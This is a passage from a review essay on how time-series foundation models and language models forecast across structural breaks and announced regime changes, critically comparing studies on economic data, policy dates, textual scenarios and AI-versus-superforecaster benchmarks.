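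The result also depends on the measure of recovery. The spread of Llama's forecast settled later than its mean, so recovery would appear slower when measured by interval width than by squared error.

### Time-series foundation models

Papers describe forecasts from both kinds of model as "zero-shot". *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label means only that nobody updated the weights on the target series. Some newer systems look up similar past series as they forecast, which gives them information that other "zero-shot" forecasters don't have.

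Most of these models have no explicit step for handling structural breaks. In their review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) contrast them with econometrics, which has separate tools for abrupt breaks and gradual drift. The newer forecasters mainly rely on recent history and on normalisation, which typically means subtracting the input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. But a transformer computes its attention weights anew for every input, so it can in principle ignore old values after a break and use them in a calm period. A method with fixed weights cannot do this.

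Normalisation alone doesn't remove a break. With the same jump of 4 and an input of 512 values, the new level is about 3.2 standard deviations above the input's mean after 16 new observations. The network can detect the change, but it must have learned how to respond. After 256 new observations, the old and new levels are at −0.9 and +0.9, and ordinary noise appears at less than half its usual size because the gap between the regimes has inflated the standard deviation.

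Old data can affect a forecast through normalisation even if the network never reads them. Sprangers and colleagues pretrained a small network on synthetic series, then gave it only the last 48 values of real hourly series, standardised using all the history provided. With a history of 96 values, the network's error was 2.4 times that of a forecast repeating the previous day's values. With the full history, it was 5.4 times. When they standardised using only the 48 values, the ratio no longer grew with the length of the history. A level shift months earlier might distort a forecast in the same way, though they did not test this.

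Dai, Cai and colleagues expect foundation models to do badly after a break, though their main text reports no experiments. They suggest, as an open hypothesis, that training on unrelated kinds of series turns such a model into a compute-heavy smoothing filter. They also argue that a model given only the history of a series cannot predict an outside shock, and that it will keep projecting the old regime with confidence. The first claim is sound, but the second doesn't follow from it. A forecasting method that repeats the last value also uses only the history, and it recovers from a jump in level after one observation.

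*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) used forecast errors to flag faulty stretches of data. This failed because the models forecast well even inside those stretches. Errors peaked where a faulty stretch began and ended but were low in between, unlike the errors of a slow smoothing filter, which should stay high long after a change. The paper concludes that the models might be better at finding change points than lasting faults.

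This is the most direct sign of adaptation in time-series foundation models, but a weak baseline would produce the same pattern. In the example with the jump of 4, repeating the last value gives an expected squared error of 18 at the break and 2 one step later. A faulty sensor stuck at one value is also very easy to forecast. The finding is therefore evidence against the slow smoothing filter, but it can't show that the models adapt better than a simple rule or that they also stay accurate in stable periods.

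*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) tests three foundation models on a change of domain, which is different from a change within a series. The data were artificial sine waves and two years of daily electricity use in one home. At a horizon of 128 steps, the average error of the model TiRex was 0.11 on waves that fit together into a regular cycle and 1.1 on irregular mixtures of waves. Even after fine-tuning for the electricity data, TimesFM, Google's model with about 500 million parameters, had a higher error (4.49) than a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained from scratch (4.28).

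The study concludes that pretraining helps mainly when new data resemble the training data. Its figures weaken that conclusion slightly, because TiRex reached 3.78 on the electricity data without fine-tuning, at the same input length and horizon. The unfamiliar behaviour was present from the start of each series, and the study reports only averages, so it doesn't settle whether the models recover when a familiar series changes.

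In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) tested six models on three datasets. Two were newly collected, to limit the chance that the models had seen the data in training. These were two hours of vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction and 17 months of hourly electricity figures for Poland's grid. The third was an existing series of daily prices for an S&P 500 fund since 1993.

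On the Polish data, the best three models had an average error of about 3.9% at 12 hours ahead, compared with 14% for ARIMA, a standard statistical method. Much of this gain may come from recognising the daily cycle, since none of the three statistical baselines simply repeated it. Forecasting the fund's price one day ahead as the last price plus a small drift gave an error of 0.79%, compared with 0.80% for TiRex. The last-value rule doubles the error, as in the earlier example, only when the noise is independent. Prices mostly keep the previous day's changes, so it is hard to improve on the last price as a forecast.

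The same study checked intervals that should contain 80% of outcomes. For vehicle counts up to 30 minutes ahead, TimesFM's intervals missed about 93% of the counts, while the coverage of TiRex and Chronos-2, a model from Amazon, stayed within six percentage points of the 80% target. TimesFM's intervals were too narrow to allow for a regime change. But the two hours of data held only two test windows of that length, and the failure may be unrelated to any change. Michael and colleagues average over all windows and leave drift in the data to future work, so their results don't settle how forecasts fare after a change either.

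Tests with short histories offer indirect support, because a forecaster has little relevant data just after a break. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared foundation models with four classical methods on 30 datasets. On seasonal datasets with fewer than 700 training values, the foundation models were the only good choice when less than a fifth of the history was available. As the history grew, classical methods overtook them on half of these datasets. Pretraining could therefore help a model learn a new regime from few examples. But a short series contains no data from an old regime, which a model would have to identify and ignore after an unannounced break.

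### Economic forecasts before and after 2020

Economic series contain real breaks, and the pandemic is the largest in recent data. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examined forecasts of economic output under shifts in level or scale. Errors rose for the classical methods but hardly changed for some pretrained models. The paper interprets this as a sign that pretraining lets them adapt to new levels. Among the other pretrained models, TimeGPT's errors rose considerably, and those of Moirai, a family of models from Salesforce, rose on some measures and fell on others.

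The paper also drew 200 random periods of at least ten quarters from 1999 to 2024 and compared each model's error with how much growth varied in each period. The large Moirai model's error rose much faster with volatility than the base version's, so a larger model is not necessarily more robust. However, the periods overlap heavily, and those with the highest variance probably all contain 2020, so they provide far fewer than 200 independent tests. A period may also have high variance because of a brief outlier, without any lasting change of regime.

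*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. Despite its title, the paper tests five time-series foundation models on 120 monthly series for the US economy. The other models tested include two standard econometric ones. A Bayesian vector autoregression forecasts many series jointly from their past values, and a factor model condenses the whole dataset into a common trend. The benchmark is a simple autoregression, which starts from a series' latest value and pulls the forecast toward a long-run mean. The researchers re-estimated it every month on all data since 1960.

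Each model's score is its root mean squared error divided by the benchmark's, so a score below 1 means the model forecast better than the benchmark. For forecasts one month ahead from 1985 to 2019, typical results were similar across models, but the worst results varied more.

| Model | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.965 | 1.10 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.983 | 1.16 |
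| Moirai, large version | 0.999 | 1.44 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 1.48 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.015 | 7.27 |

Carriero and colleagues later told a conference that the foundation models' accuracy "varies wildly" for persistent series, which stay close to their recent values. Their paper reports that TimesFM's forecasts of some interest-rate spreads went wrong for years at a time, in the late 1980s and again from 2017 to 2019. Errors in those years may be unrelated to a break, which is another reason to compare errors after a change with errors before it.

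From 2020 to 2022, all the models became less accurate relative to the benchmark. Among the foundation models, only the large version of Moirai kept up with the factor model and the better of two Bayesian autoregressions. The econometric models also made some very large errors, mainly in the second half of 2020. Outliers may again be the cause, because a method that treats the collapse of spring 2020 as ordinary data will extrapolate from it.

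The paper's conclusion is more optimistic than these results. It describes relatively stronger performance after the pandemic and suggests that foundation models may have advantages in handling structural breaks. The detailed comparison supports this for at most one of the five models, and that model only matched the best econometric methods. The models' training data also include the pandemic period, so lookahead bias may partly explain even this result.

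In the earlier period, TimesFM predicted the fall in US housing starts around the 2007 financial crisis almost perfectly twelve months ahead, with about half the benchmark's error. The econometric models picked up the fall only after a delay, as a forecaster without advance knowledge should. TimesFM's training data cover those years, as Carriero and colleagues note, so its accuracy may reflect advance knowledge of the outcome.

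The averages for 2020 to 2022 cannot show how fast any model recovered. Squaring the errors gives a few bad months great influence. If 31 monthly forecasts miss by 1 and one misses by 10, the root mean squared error is 2.0, about twice what it would be without the bad month. It would be the same whether the other errors had shrunk quickly or never grown. To limit the effect of extreme values, the researchers also left out all forecasts made from March to June 2020. That is reasonable for an average, but those four months would matter most in a month-by-month plot of the errors. The study produced a forecast for every month and series, so the same design could produce that plot, ideally with models whose training data end before 2020.

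## What a model does when it is told that a change is coming

Some regime changes come with notice. A government sets the start date of a new health policy, a central bank publishes its calendar of meetings, and a city might announce that the bridge on the friend's route to the coffee shop will open on Monday. The forecaster then has less to work out from the data, and how much less depends on whether the notice gives the date of the change, its direction, or a label for the regime now in force.

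### Date, direction and label

A forecaster who is told the date of a change knows when to stop relying on old data. The hazard rate is zero before that date and one on it, so the forecaster has no reason to hedge earlier and doesn't need time to detect the change afterwards. A direction, such as "she will start arriving earlier", narrows down the new regime but leaves its starting date open. A label, such as "bridge closed for repairs", identifies the current regime, which helps a forecaster who has data from earlier closures.

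A variant of the earlier example, with noise of standard deviation 1, shows the size of the difference. Suppose the level jumps by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 4, and is equally likely to jump up or down. In the label case, the series instead moves to a familiar level, for which the forecaster has 100 earlier values.

| What the forecaster knows | Expected squared error, first new value | Expected squared error, second new value |
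|---|---|---|
| Nothing (keeps the old level) | 17 | 17 |
| Date | 17 | 1.9 |
| Date and direction | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Correct label of a familiar regime | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Knowing only the date of a change doesn't improve the point forecast of the first new value, because the jump could go either way. It only justifies widening the 80% interval for that day, from ±1.3 to ±5.3. The date helps one step later, when the forecaster can drop the old level without having to consider whether the first odd value was a fluke. Knowing the direction helps mainly before any new data arrive. A correct regime label makes the date and direction almost unnecessary, but a program that computes the label from recent data has to detect the change first, so the label comes late.

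### Policy changes in Thai disease data

Dudley and colleagues tested whether giving a model the date of a government policy change improves its forecasts, using infectious-disease data from Thailand for 1980 to 2021. They cut the data into windows of 30 time steps, each around one such change, and forecast them with TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts one column of a table from the others. TabPFN is not a language model, and it received no text about the policies.

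Each row of the table was one time step, with columns for its position in the window, the standardised observation, and the direction in which the policy should move the series. Two of the three versions also had a column for the distance to the change, either as a plain number or as sine and cosine waves. The model received the test window up to the present and, as examples, the windows for other policy changes, including some from other diseases. It then forecast the next three steps. The change came at step 12 in the test window and anywhere from step 10 to step 20 in the examples.

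The distance column cut the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. A forecast made at step 11 covers steps 12 to 14, so most of it falls in the new regime. The model continued the old pattern when it didn't have the distance, but with the column it could align the examples and use how other series had behaved one or two steps after a policy change. The advantage faded as observations from the new regime arrived.

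All three versions had the direction of the effect, so the 25% measures what a date adds once the direction is known. In the table above, the error on the first new value falls only when the forecaster has both the date and the direction, so a date alone would probably have helped these forecasts less. The version without the distance column could learn the likely range of dates from its examples, as could the small transformers with "no information".

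The direction column could also have made the task too easy. If the researchers chose "up" or "down" after looking at the outcome, the model received part of the answer. Standardising each series over its whole window would leak more, because the model could then infer from the values before the change how far the later ones lie above or below them. Either problem would affect all three versions, so comparing them would still be informative, but the errors would be too low.

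### Federal Reserve meetings

The second test used two daily series, the effective federal funds rate (the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers) and the S&P 500 stock index. TabPFN forecast the next day's value from the current value, the ten before it, the latest change, and the average and spread of the last five days. Two versions also received the number of business days to or from the nearest Federal Reserve policy statement. The researchers fitted the model on about three years of data, tested it on the next 21 business days, and moved the window forward.

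For both series, the plain count of days gave the lowest average error, the sine and cosine version was slightly worse, and the version without dates was worst. Dudley and colleagues plot the averages with standard errors, but they describe only this ranking in the text. Separate error bars are a poor guide to whether the versions differ, because all three forecast the same days and a turbulent day raises the error of each. The right test is the average same-day difference in error between two versions, with its standard error.

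The averages cover all days, but the Federal Reserve holds only about eight scheduled meetings a year, or one every 31 trading days. If all days were equally hard to forecast, and giving the model the date cut the error by a quarter on one day per meeting and had no effect on other days, the overall error would fall by only 0.8%. The gain could also come from ordinary days if the model used the count as a kind of calendar. Measuring errors separately for the days around meetings would distinguish these cases, as would a control with made-up meeting dates spaced like the real ones.

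A meeting date also contains less information than the date of a Thai policy change. The Federal Reserve often leaves rates alone, and the model was not given the direction of any change. The date only raises the probability of a change on that day. The ideal response would mostly be to widen the forecast interval, but the average absolute error of a single-value forecast cannot measure that.

### Examples chosen by a market label

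Asaad, Mohajer Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026), in *Regime-Aware Financial Volatility Forecasting via In-Context Learning*, used a label with a language model, gpt-4o-mini. The model had to forecast the next day's volatility, which they measured as the square of the day's return. Their method works as follows:

1. From the training data, build a pool of 500 worked examples. For each, the model makes a forecast, sees the true answer and its error, and revises the forecast three times.
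2. Label an example "high" if the volatility it was meant to forecast is in the top fifth of the training data, and "low" otherwise.
3. On a test day, average the volatility of the last three days. If the average exceeds a fixed threshold, label the current market "high".
4. Pick five examples, with a larger share of "high" ones if the market is "high", and put them in the prompt before the last seven days of data.

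A simple rule outside the language model therefore does the detection, and the label affects the forecast only through the choice of examples. The table gives the mean absolute error, with the two best classical methods for comparison. "Volatile days" are days when volatility turned out to exceed the step 2 threshold.

| Method | S&P 500, all days | S&P 500, volatile days | Nasdaq, all days | Euro–dollar rate, all days |
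|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (classical) | 1.17 | 4.85 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| GJR-GARCH (classical) | 1.33 | 3.76 | 1.97 | 0.26 |
| Language model, no examples | 1.72 | 5.09 | 2.32 | 0.37 |
| Five random examples | 1.22 | 3.12 | 1.80 | 0.24 |
| Five examples in a fixed mix of "high" and "low" | 1.18 | 3.09 | 1.72 | 0.21 |
| Five examples chosen by the estimated label | 1.14 | 2.73 | 1.67 | 0.19 |

Most of the improvement came from including examples in the prompt. On the S&P 500, random examples provided 86% of the total improvement over the prompt without examples. The estimated label provided 7% overall and 15% on volatile days. Its overall share was 8% for the Nasdaq and 11% for the exchange rate.

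The label adds no new information about the present, because the rule computes it from three of the seven days already in the model's prompt. If the model had recognised the regime and known how to respond, choosing the examples for it should have added little. The extra gain suggests that the model did not fully use those numbers by itself. It is also unclear how much the model contributes once it has the examples. The five examples show how large the answers usually are, so averaging their answers might already give a decent forecast. That average would be a useful baseline, as would a classical method given the same label.

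On volatile days, the method cut the error on the S&P 500 by about 27% relative to the best classical method (2.73 against 3.76), but the paper's introduction presents this as the overall reduction. Over all days, the improvement on HAR is under 3%, and Asaad and colleagues report no error bars. Their S&P 500 figures are also slightly inconsistent. The errors on calm days, volatile days and all days imply that 20% of the test days were volatile for the classical methods, but 23% or 24% for the three methods with examples. The methods may therefore not have forecast exactly the same days.

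"High" and "low" are also not regimes in the sense used here. A market whose volatility never changed would still have a fifth of its days in the top fifth, because some daily returns are larger than others. A method that always forecasts higher volatility will do better on days that turn out volatile, whether or not it detects a regime change. The label-based choice did slightly raise the S&P 500 error on calm days, from 0.61 with the fixed mix to 0.65.

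### Announcements in words

A language model can also read the announcement of a change. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) contains 71 forecasting tasks in which the text gives information that is missing from the numbers. In one, the forecaster is told that a heatwave lasting about three hours will raise a city's electricity use to about five times the usual level. In another, a cash machine has been closed for seven days out of every fourteen, and the forecaster is told to assume no more closures. A forecaster who saw only the numbers would predict that the closures would continue.

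Their score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, gives extra weight to the time steps the text is about, and penalises forecasts that break a stated limit. Lower is better. These are the results for the tasks with information about the future:

| Model | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.392 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4o | 0.376 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.389 | 0.194 |
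| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.236 | 0.218 |
| Lag-Llama (time-series foundation model) | 0.292 | cannot read text |

Adding the text cut the largest model's error by about four fifths but barely helped the smallest. Without the text, all the larger models did worse than Lag-Llama, so their advantage came from using the text, not from better numerical forecasting. The benefit also depended on the prompt. When the researchers prompted Llama 3 70B for one value at a time instead of the whole forecast, adding the text raised its error from 0.353 to 0.847.

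Text could also make forecasts worse. Some forecasts missed by more than five times the range of the true values, and Williams and colleagues capped the score to keep these from dominating the averages. On tasks that describe causal relationships, the text raised GPT-4o's error from 0.504 to 0.858.

Many of the texts leave the model little to infer. The heatwave notice gives the date, duration, direction and size of the change. Another task gives upper and lower limits for the forecast, which the researchers took from the true outcome. Success on such tasks shows that a model can turn a sentence into numbers, which is useful but much easier than judging the effect of a new policy.

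GPT-4, an older model, gained little from less explicit text. *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024) gave it captions and descriptions for 2,000 series, and some of this text described the part to be forecast. The forecast improved in 1,040 cases (52%) and got worse in the rest.

### Irrelevant text

*What If TSF* (Jang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to the content of a text by keeping the series fixed and changing only the scenario. Comparing forecasts made with and without text cannot show this. The 114 cases came from natural gas prices, a dollar index and opinion polls. The researchers first had each model forecast without a scenario, then checked whether a scenario moved the forecast in the right direction, whether opposite scenarios moved the forecasts apart, whether a stronger version moved the forecast further, and whether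 an irrelevant text left it nearly unchanged.

| Model | Right direction | Opposites apart | Stronger moves further | Irrelevant text ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 78% | 65% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 68% | 54% | 71% |
| MoiraiAgent | 90% | 84% | 77% | 72% |

A model that ignored all text would score 100% in the last column and zero in the others, and one that moved its forecasts at random would get the direction right at most half the time. GPT-4o clearly uses the content of the text. Mistral's 54% for stronger scenarios is close to chance. MoiraiAgent, which combines GPT-4o with a numerical forecasting model, got the direction right slightly more often than GPT-4o alone but reacted to irrelevant text about twice as often.

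Getting the size of the revision right was harder. A true scenario reduced GPT-4o's squared error by 15% on average but helped in only 66% of cases. When Jang and colleagues compared the revisions with what happened in similar real cases, GPT-4o's were 11% better than making no revision, and Mistral's were 5% worse. Even these gains may be larger than the models would achieve in ordinary periods, because the researchers selected periods in which three numerical models had all persistently missed in the same direction, which gave text more room to help.

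Systems trained to combine a numerical forecaster with a text encoder are a separate case because users don't prompt them like chatbots. In *Semantics or Structure*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three of these systems on a standard dataset. They removed each text or replaced it with a fixed phrase, text from another date, or text on another subject. The average error changed by less than 0.5% in every case. Even a sentence listing the true future values made no real difference, though these encoders may not process written numbers as quantities.

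Two of the systems had appeared to gain about 2% and 8% from text. But switching off the text in the software also switched off a column of numerical forecasts, and Sridhar and colleagues traced the gain to that column. *Fidel-TS* (2025) found that another trained system, FIATS, did depend on the right text for its gain. With text from random dates, FIATS did about as badly as with no text, or worse. Anyone who claims that a model uses an announcement should therefore also report its error with the wrong announcement.

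### Announced causes with unfamiliar effects

These tests of written scenarios used language models from 2024 or earlier. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but announced the changes as numbers instead of sentences. Its series come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In the history of each series, one to five input settings change for a while and the series responds. The model then receives the future settings, which show when the inputs will change and by how much, and must forecast the response. It has to infer the direction and size of the effect from the history.

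In half the tasks, the future settings repeat an earlier event, and in the other half they go beyond anything in the history. A model's score is the percentage by which its error is lower than the error of a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Model | Repeated event | New settings | New settings, one input | New settings, five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 50% | 75% | 19% |
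| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 43% | 75% | 15% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% | 12% | −50% |

Both language models used the announced settings well when they could copy a past response, but did much worse when they had to extrapolate. More past events helped. With new settings, Claude's score rose from 24% in the tasks with the least history to 58% in those with the most. Time-series foundation models that accept future inputs showed the same drop, but once there were five inputs, the best of them scored 27%, higher than both language models.

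Some of this drop is unavoidable. If five inputs have changed together only once or twice, no forecaster could tell from the history how much each contributed, or therefore work out the effect of a new combination. Ashok and colleagues deliberately included such tasks because they occur in practice. The scores with one input are therefore the fairer test of extrapolation, and the language models did well on those tasks.

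Gains on real data tend to be smaller, partly because known future inputs explain only some of what happens. In *t0*, a report on their own time-series foundation model, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) found that inputs known in advance raised the model's score on this type of scale by 6.3 percentage points across 30 tasks.

### Following an announcement and finding a change

In all these tests, the model was given some or all of what it would otherwise have had to detect. The Thai experiment supplied the date and direction of the change, the volatility study used a rule to label the market, and the heatwave task described the whole change in words. Good results show that a model can apply this information, which is a different ability from finding an unannounced change in the data. In the Thai experiment, the best sign that a model can find such a change is that the version without the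 date caught up once it had enough observations from the new regime.

A model can also score well by trusting every announcement. Williams and colleagues altered the series in their tasks to match the text, so the text is true. Real announcements are less reliable. If announcements of a fivefold rise in electricity use came true 80% of the time and use otherwise stayed normal, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 times the usual level. On a benchmark where the announced rise always happens, a model that forecasts 4.2 would score worse than one that forecasts 5.

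Researchers could use a false date to test whether a model reads the data or only follows instructions. They would give it the same series with the true date of the change, with no date, and with a date on which nothing happens. A model that only follows instructions would change its forecast on the false date and stay wrong. One that also reads the data would return to the old forecast after a few observations, and would still notice the real change when it came. News reports are harder to use because they seldom give a change's date, direction and size, and a forecaster must first judge whether they announce a change at all.

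## Forecasting world events when old patterns stop holding

A forecaster asked whether a government will fall by the end of June has to rely mostly on news reports. There is seldom a long series of numbers to continue, and the question gets a single answer, yes or no. A regime here means a period in which governments fall for much the same reasons and about equally often. A war or a new election law can end that period, and the record of earlier governments then becomes much less useful for forecasting.

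### Old facts and old rates

Because its weights no longer change, a language model can get information about events after its knowledge cutoff only from the prompt or a search tool. One sentence in the prompt can correct an outdated fact, such as who is prime minister, but outdated rates are harder to correct. If coalitions now break up three times as often as they did in the training text, no single news report gives the new rate, and the model has to infer it from a few recent cases. Searching may not help, because the model has to identify the old rate as possibly outdated before it looks for evidence of a change.

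Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. If a country's government fell in 4 of the last 80 quarters, the base rate is 5% per quarter. Using that figure for the next quarter assumes that the old pattern will continue. That assumption is usually reasonable, but when the pattern changes, a base rate calculated from a long record adjusts slowly. If the true rate jumps to 25%, the government will fall about once in the next four quarters, and the base rate will rise only to 5 in 84, or about 6%.

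Language models are good at finding and using base rates. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls this their main advantage over people, because they have time to ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates and detailed analysis. The advantage should be greatest when the past is a good guide to the future.

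The past may be a poor guide to progress in AI. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Starting from a base rate may work worse here than reasoning from a general idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models. The post also gives a more charitable explanation, which is that advances in AI are correlated, so several years of underestimates may amount to one mistake.

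### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on the probabilities they give for future events, so no system can have trained on the answers. It compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates its "dataset" questions from sources such as economic and conflict databases.

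The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. Superforecasters then led by 0.017 points on the Brier score, a measure of error. AI seems to have caught up earlier than projected. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain the remaining difference. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

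The human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects to this, and adds that developers can now prepare for the dataset questions because they know what kind to expect. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the complaint that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objections are reasonable.

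Tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions avoid the first problem, and recent results are close. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

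The leading entries usually combine several language models with search and other tools. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a plain model such as ChatGPT or Claude is about six months behind them.

### A good score without foreseeing any change

These standings average over all questions, so, as with numerical series, they can hide how a forecaster does when a pattern breaks. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

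Suppose that 100 questions each ask whether some situation will change by a certain date, and that five of them resolve to a change. A forecaster who always says 5% scores

(95 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95²) / 100 = 0.0475.

Two other forecasters notice warning signs in 15 cases, including all five real changes, and give the other 85 cases a 2% chance of change. They differ only in the probability they give the 15 cases with warning signs.

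| Forecaster | Score on the 5 changes | Score on all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Always 5% | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| 70% after a warning sign, otherwise 2% | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| 33% after a warning sign, otherwise 2% | 0.44 | 0.034 |

The second forecaster has a very good average score but predicted none of the changes. The third gave a 70% chance to every real change but has a worse average, because ten of the warnings were false alarms. Only a third of the warnings were followed by a change, so 70% was too high. At 33%, the same warnings would give the best score of all, so the Brier score rewards a forecaster who can see changes coming. But the average alone isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster has this ability or merely knows that most things stay the same.

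Scoring only the five changes would be no better, because a forecaster who predicts a change every time would win. A fair test has to choose its questions using information that forecasters could have in advance, such as whether a major event has occurred in the country concerned since the model's knowledge cutoff. It should then compare the model with a forecaster who uses only the old base rate. The July ForecastBench results divide the questions by source, so they do not provide this comparison.

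Low Brier scores are also hard to compare across question sets. The 5% forecaster's score of 0.0475 looks better than the 0.081 that the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported for superforecasters only because nearly all of the invented questions have the same answer.

### Revising a forecast after a headline

A more direct test is to give a model some news and see how far its forecast moves. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a benchmark called EvolveCast to do this:

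1. Take a yes/no question from Metaculus that has at least 100 human forecasts.
2. Treat a new user comment on the question as a sign that something has happened, and find the news article from the preceding week that best matches the comment.
3. Ask the model for a probability on a scale from 1 to 10, telling it that today is the day the question opened. Ask again with the article's headline and date.
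4. Compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

This gave 1,613 pairs of questions and headlines. The models were three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three similar models without its training in step-by-step reasoning. Yuan and colleagues sorted each revision into up, down or no change, and the models matched the crowd in 22% to 35% of cases. When asked directly which way the headline should move the forecast, the best model matched the crowd in 49% of cases. The two larger reasoning models matched the crowd about three percentage points less often when given every headline since the question opened instead of just the latest. Telling the models the crowd's forecast made no measurable difference.

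Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often revise in the right direction but by far too little. Their figures don't firmly support either the claim about direction or the one about size. Agreement of 35% on direction is poor with three options, although the direct question gave a better result. For size, they report the mean squared difference between the model's revision and the crowd's, which implies a typical gap of 15 or 16 percentage points. This measure doesn't distinguish between moving too little and moving too much. A comparison with the gap for a forecaster who never revises would have helped.

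The design also makes a correct revision look too small. In the main test the model sees one headline, so it has reason to move less than the crowd, whose revision reflects everything that has happened since the question opened. A model that answers in whole numbers can move only in steps of about ten points, but any movement by the crowd counts as a change.

The formula for the crowd's confidence may have a more serious problem. As printed, it uses the probability the crowd gave to the correct outcome, while the model's figure is the probability of "yes". If the researchers calculated it that way, the two figures would move in opposite directions on every question that resolved "no", even when the model and the crowd agreed. The formula also shrinks large movements, so a crowd going from 50% to 90% counts as going from 50% to 70%.

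Larger models also revise inconsistently. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on sets of invented situations in which the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker. The models' probabilities should have risen or fallen with the evidence, but they moved the wrong way 27% to 47% of the time, depending on the model. Unlike EvolveCast, this test doesn't need a human crowd as a standard, because the evidence determines the right direction.

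Conditional questions ask for a forecast on the assumption that a change has happened, for example how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts also said that when a model is asked to assume fast AI progress, it raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what would follow. A model like this could accept that a regime had changed and still forecast badly.

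### A war followed in eleven stages

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the war between Iran and the United States and Israel in early 2026. The war began after the models were trained, which rules out lookahead bias from their training data. The researchers divided the period from February 27 to March 6 into eleven stages and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would retaliate or whether gas prices would rise. At each stage, the models received up to about 120,000 tokens of news published before that moment and gave a probability for each event.

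Li and colleagues score the forecasts as one minus the average absolute error, so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who always says 50% gets 0.5. The average score was 0.72. The models did best on the economic effects of the war (0.79) and worst on its spread to other countries and on political decisions (both 0.67). This scoring method rewards extreme forecasts, even when they are overconfident. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. GPT-5.4's low average of 0.63 may therefore be due partly to cautious forecasts.

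In June 2025, Iran responded with restraint to a short campaign of strikes. After the first strikes of the new war, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash in the study argued that this precedent no longer applied, because Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and had less to fear from escalation. Their argument is consistent with recognising that an old pattern had stopped holding, but they may have taken it from the more than a hundred articles about the crisis they had just read.

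The models' forecasts of how the war would end also changed. Before the strikes, all of them forecast a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. By the last stage, they mostly forecast an informal pause in the fighting after four to eight weeks, and a lasting settlement only after months or years. The researchers summarized the models' answers by hand. They asked every question separately, so no prompt included a model's earlier forecasts. The change therefore shows that new articles in a prompt can lead to a different forecast, but not how readily a model gives up a forecast it has already made.

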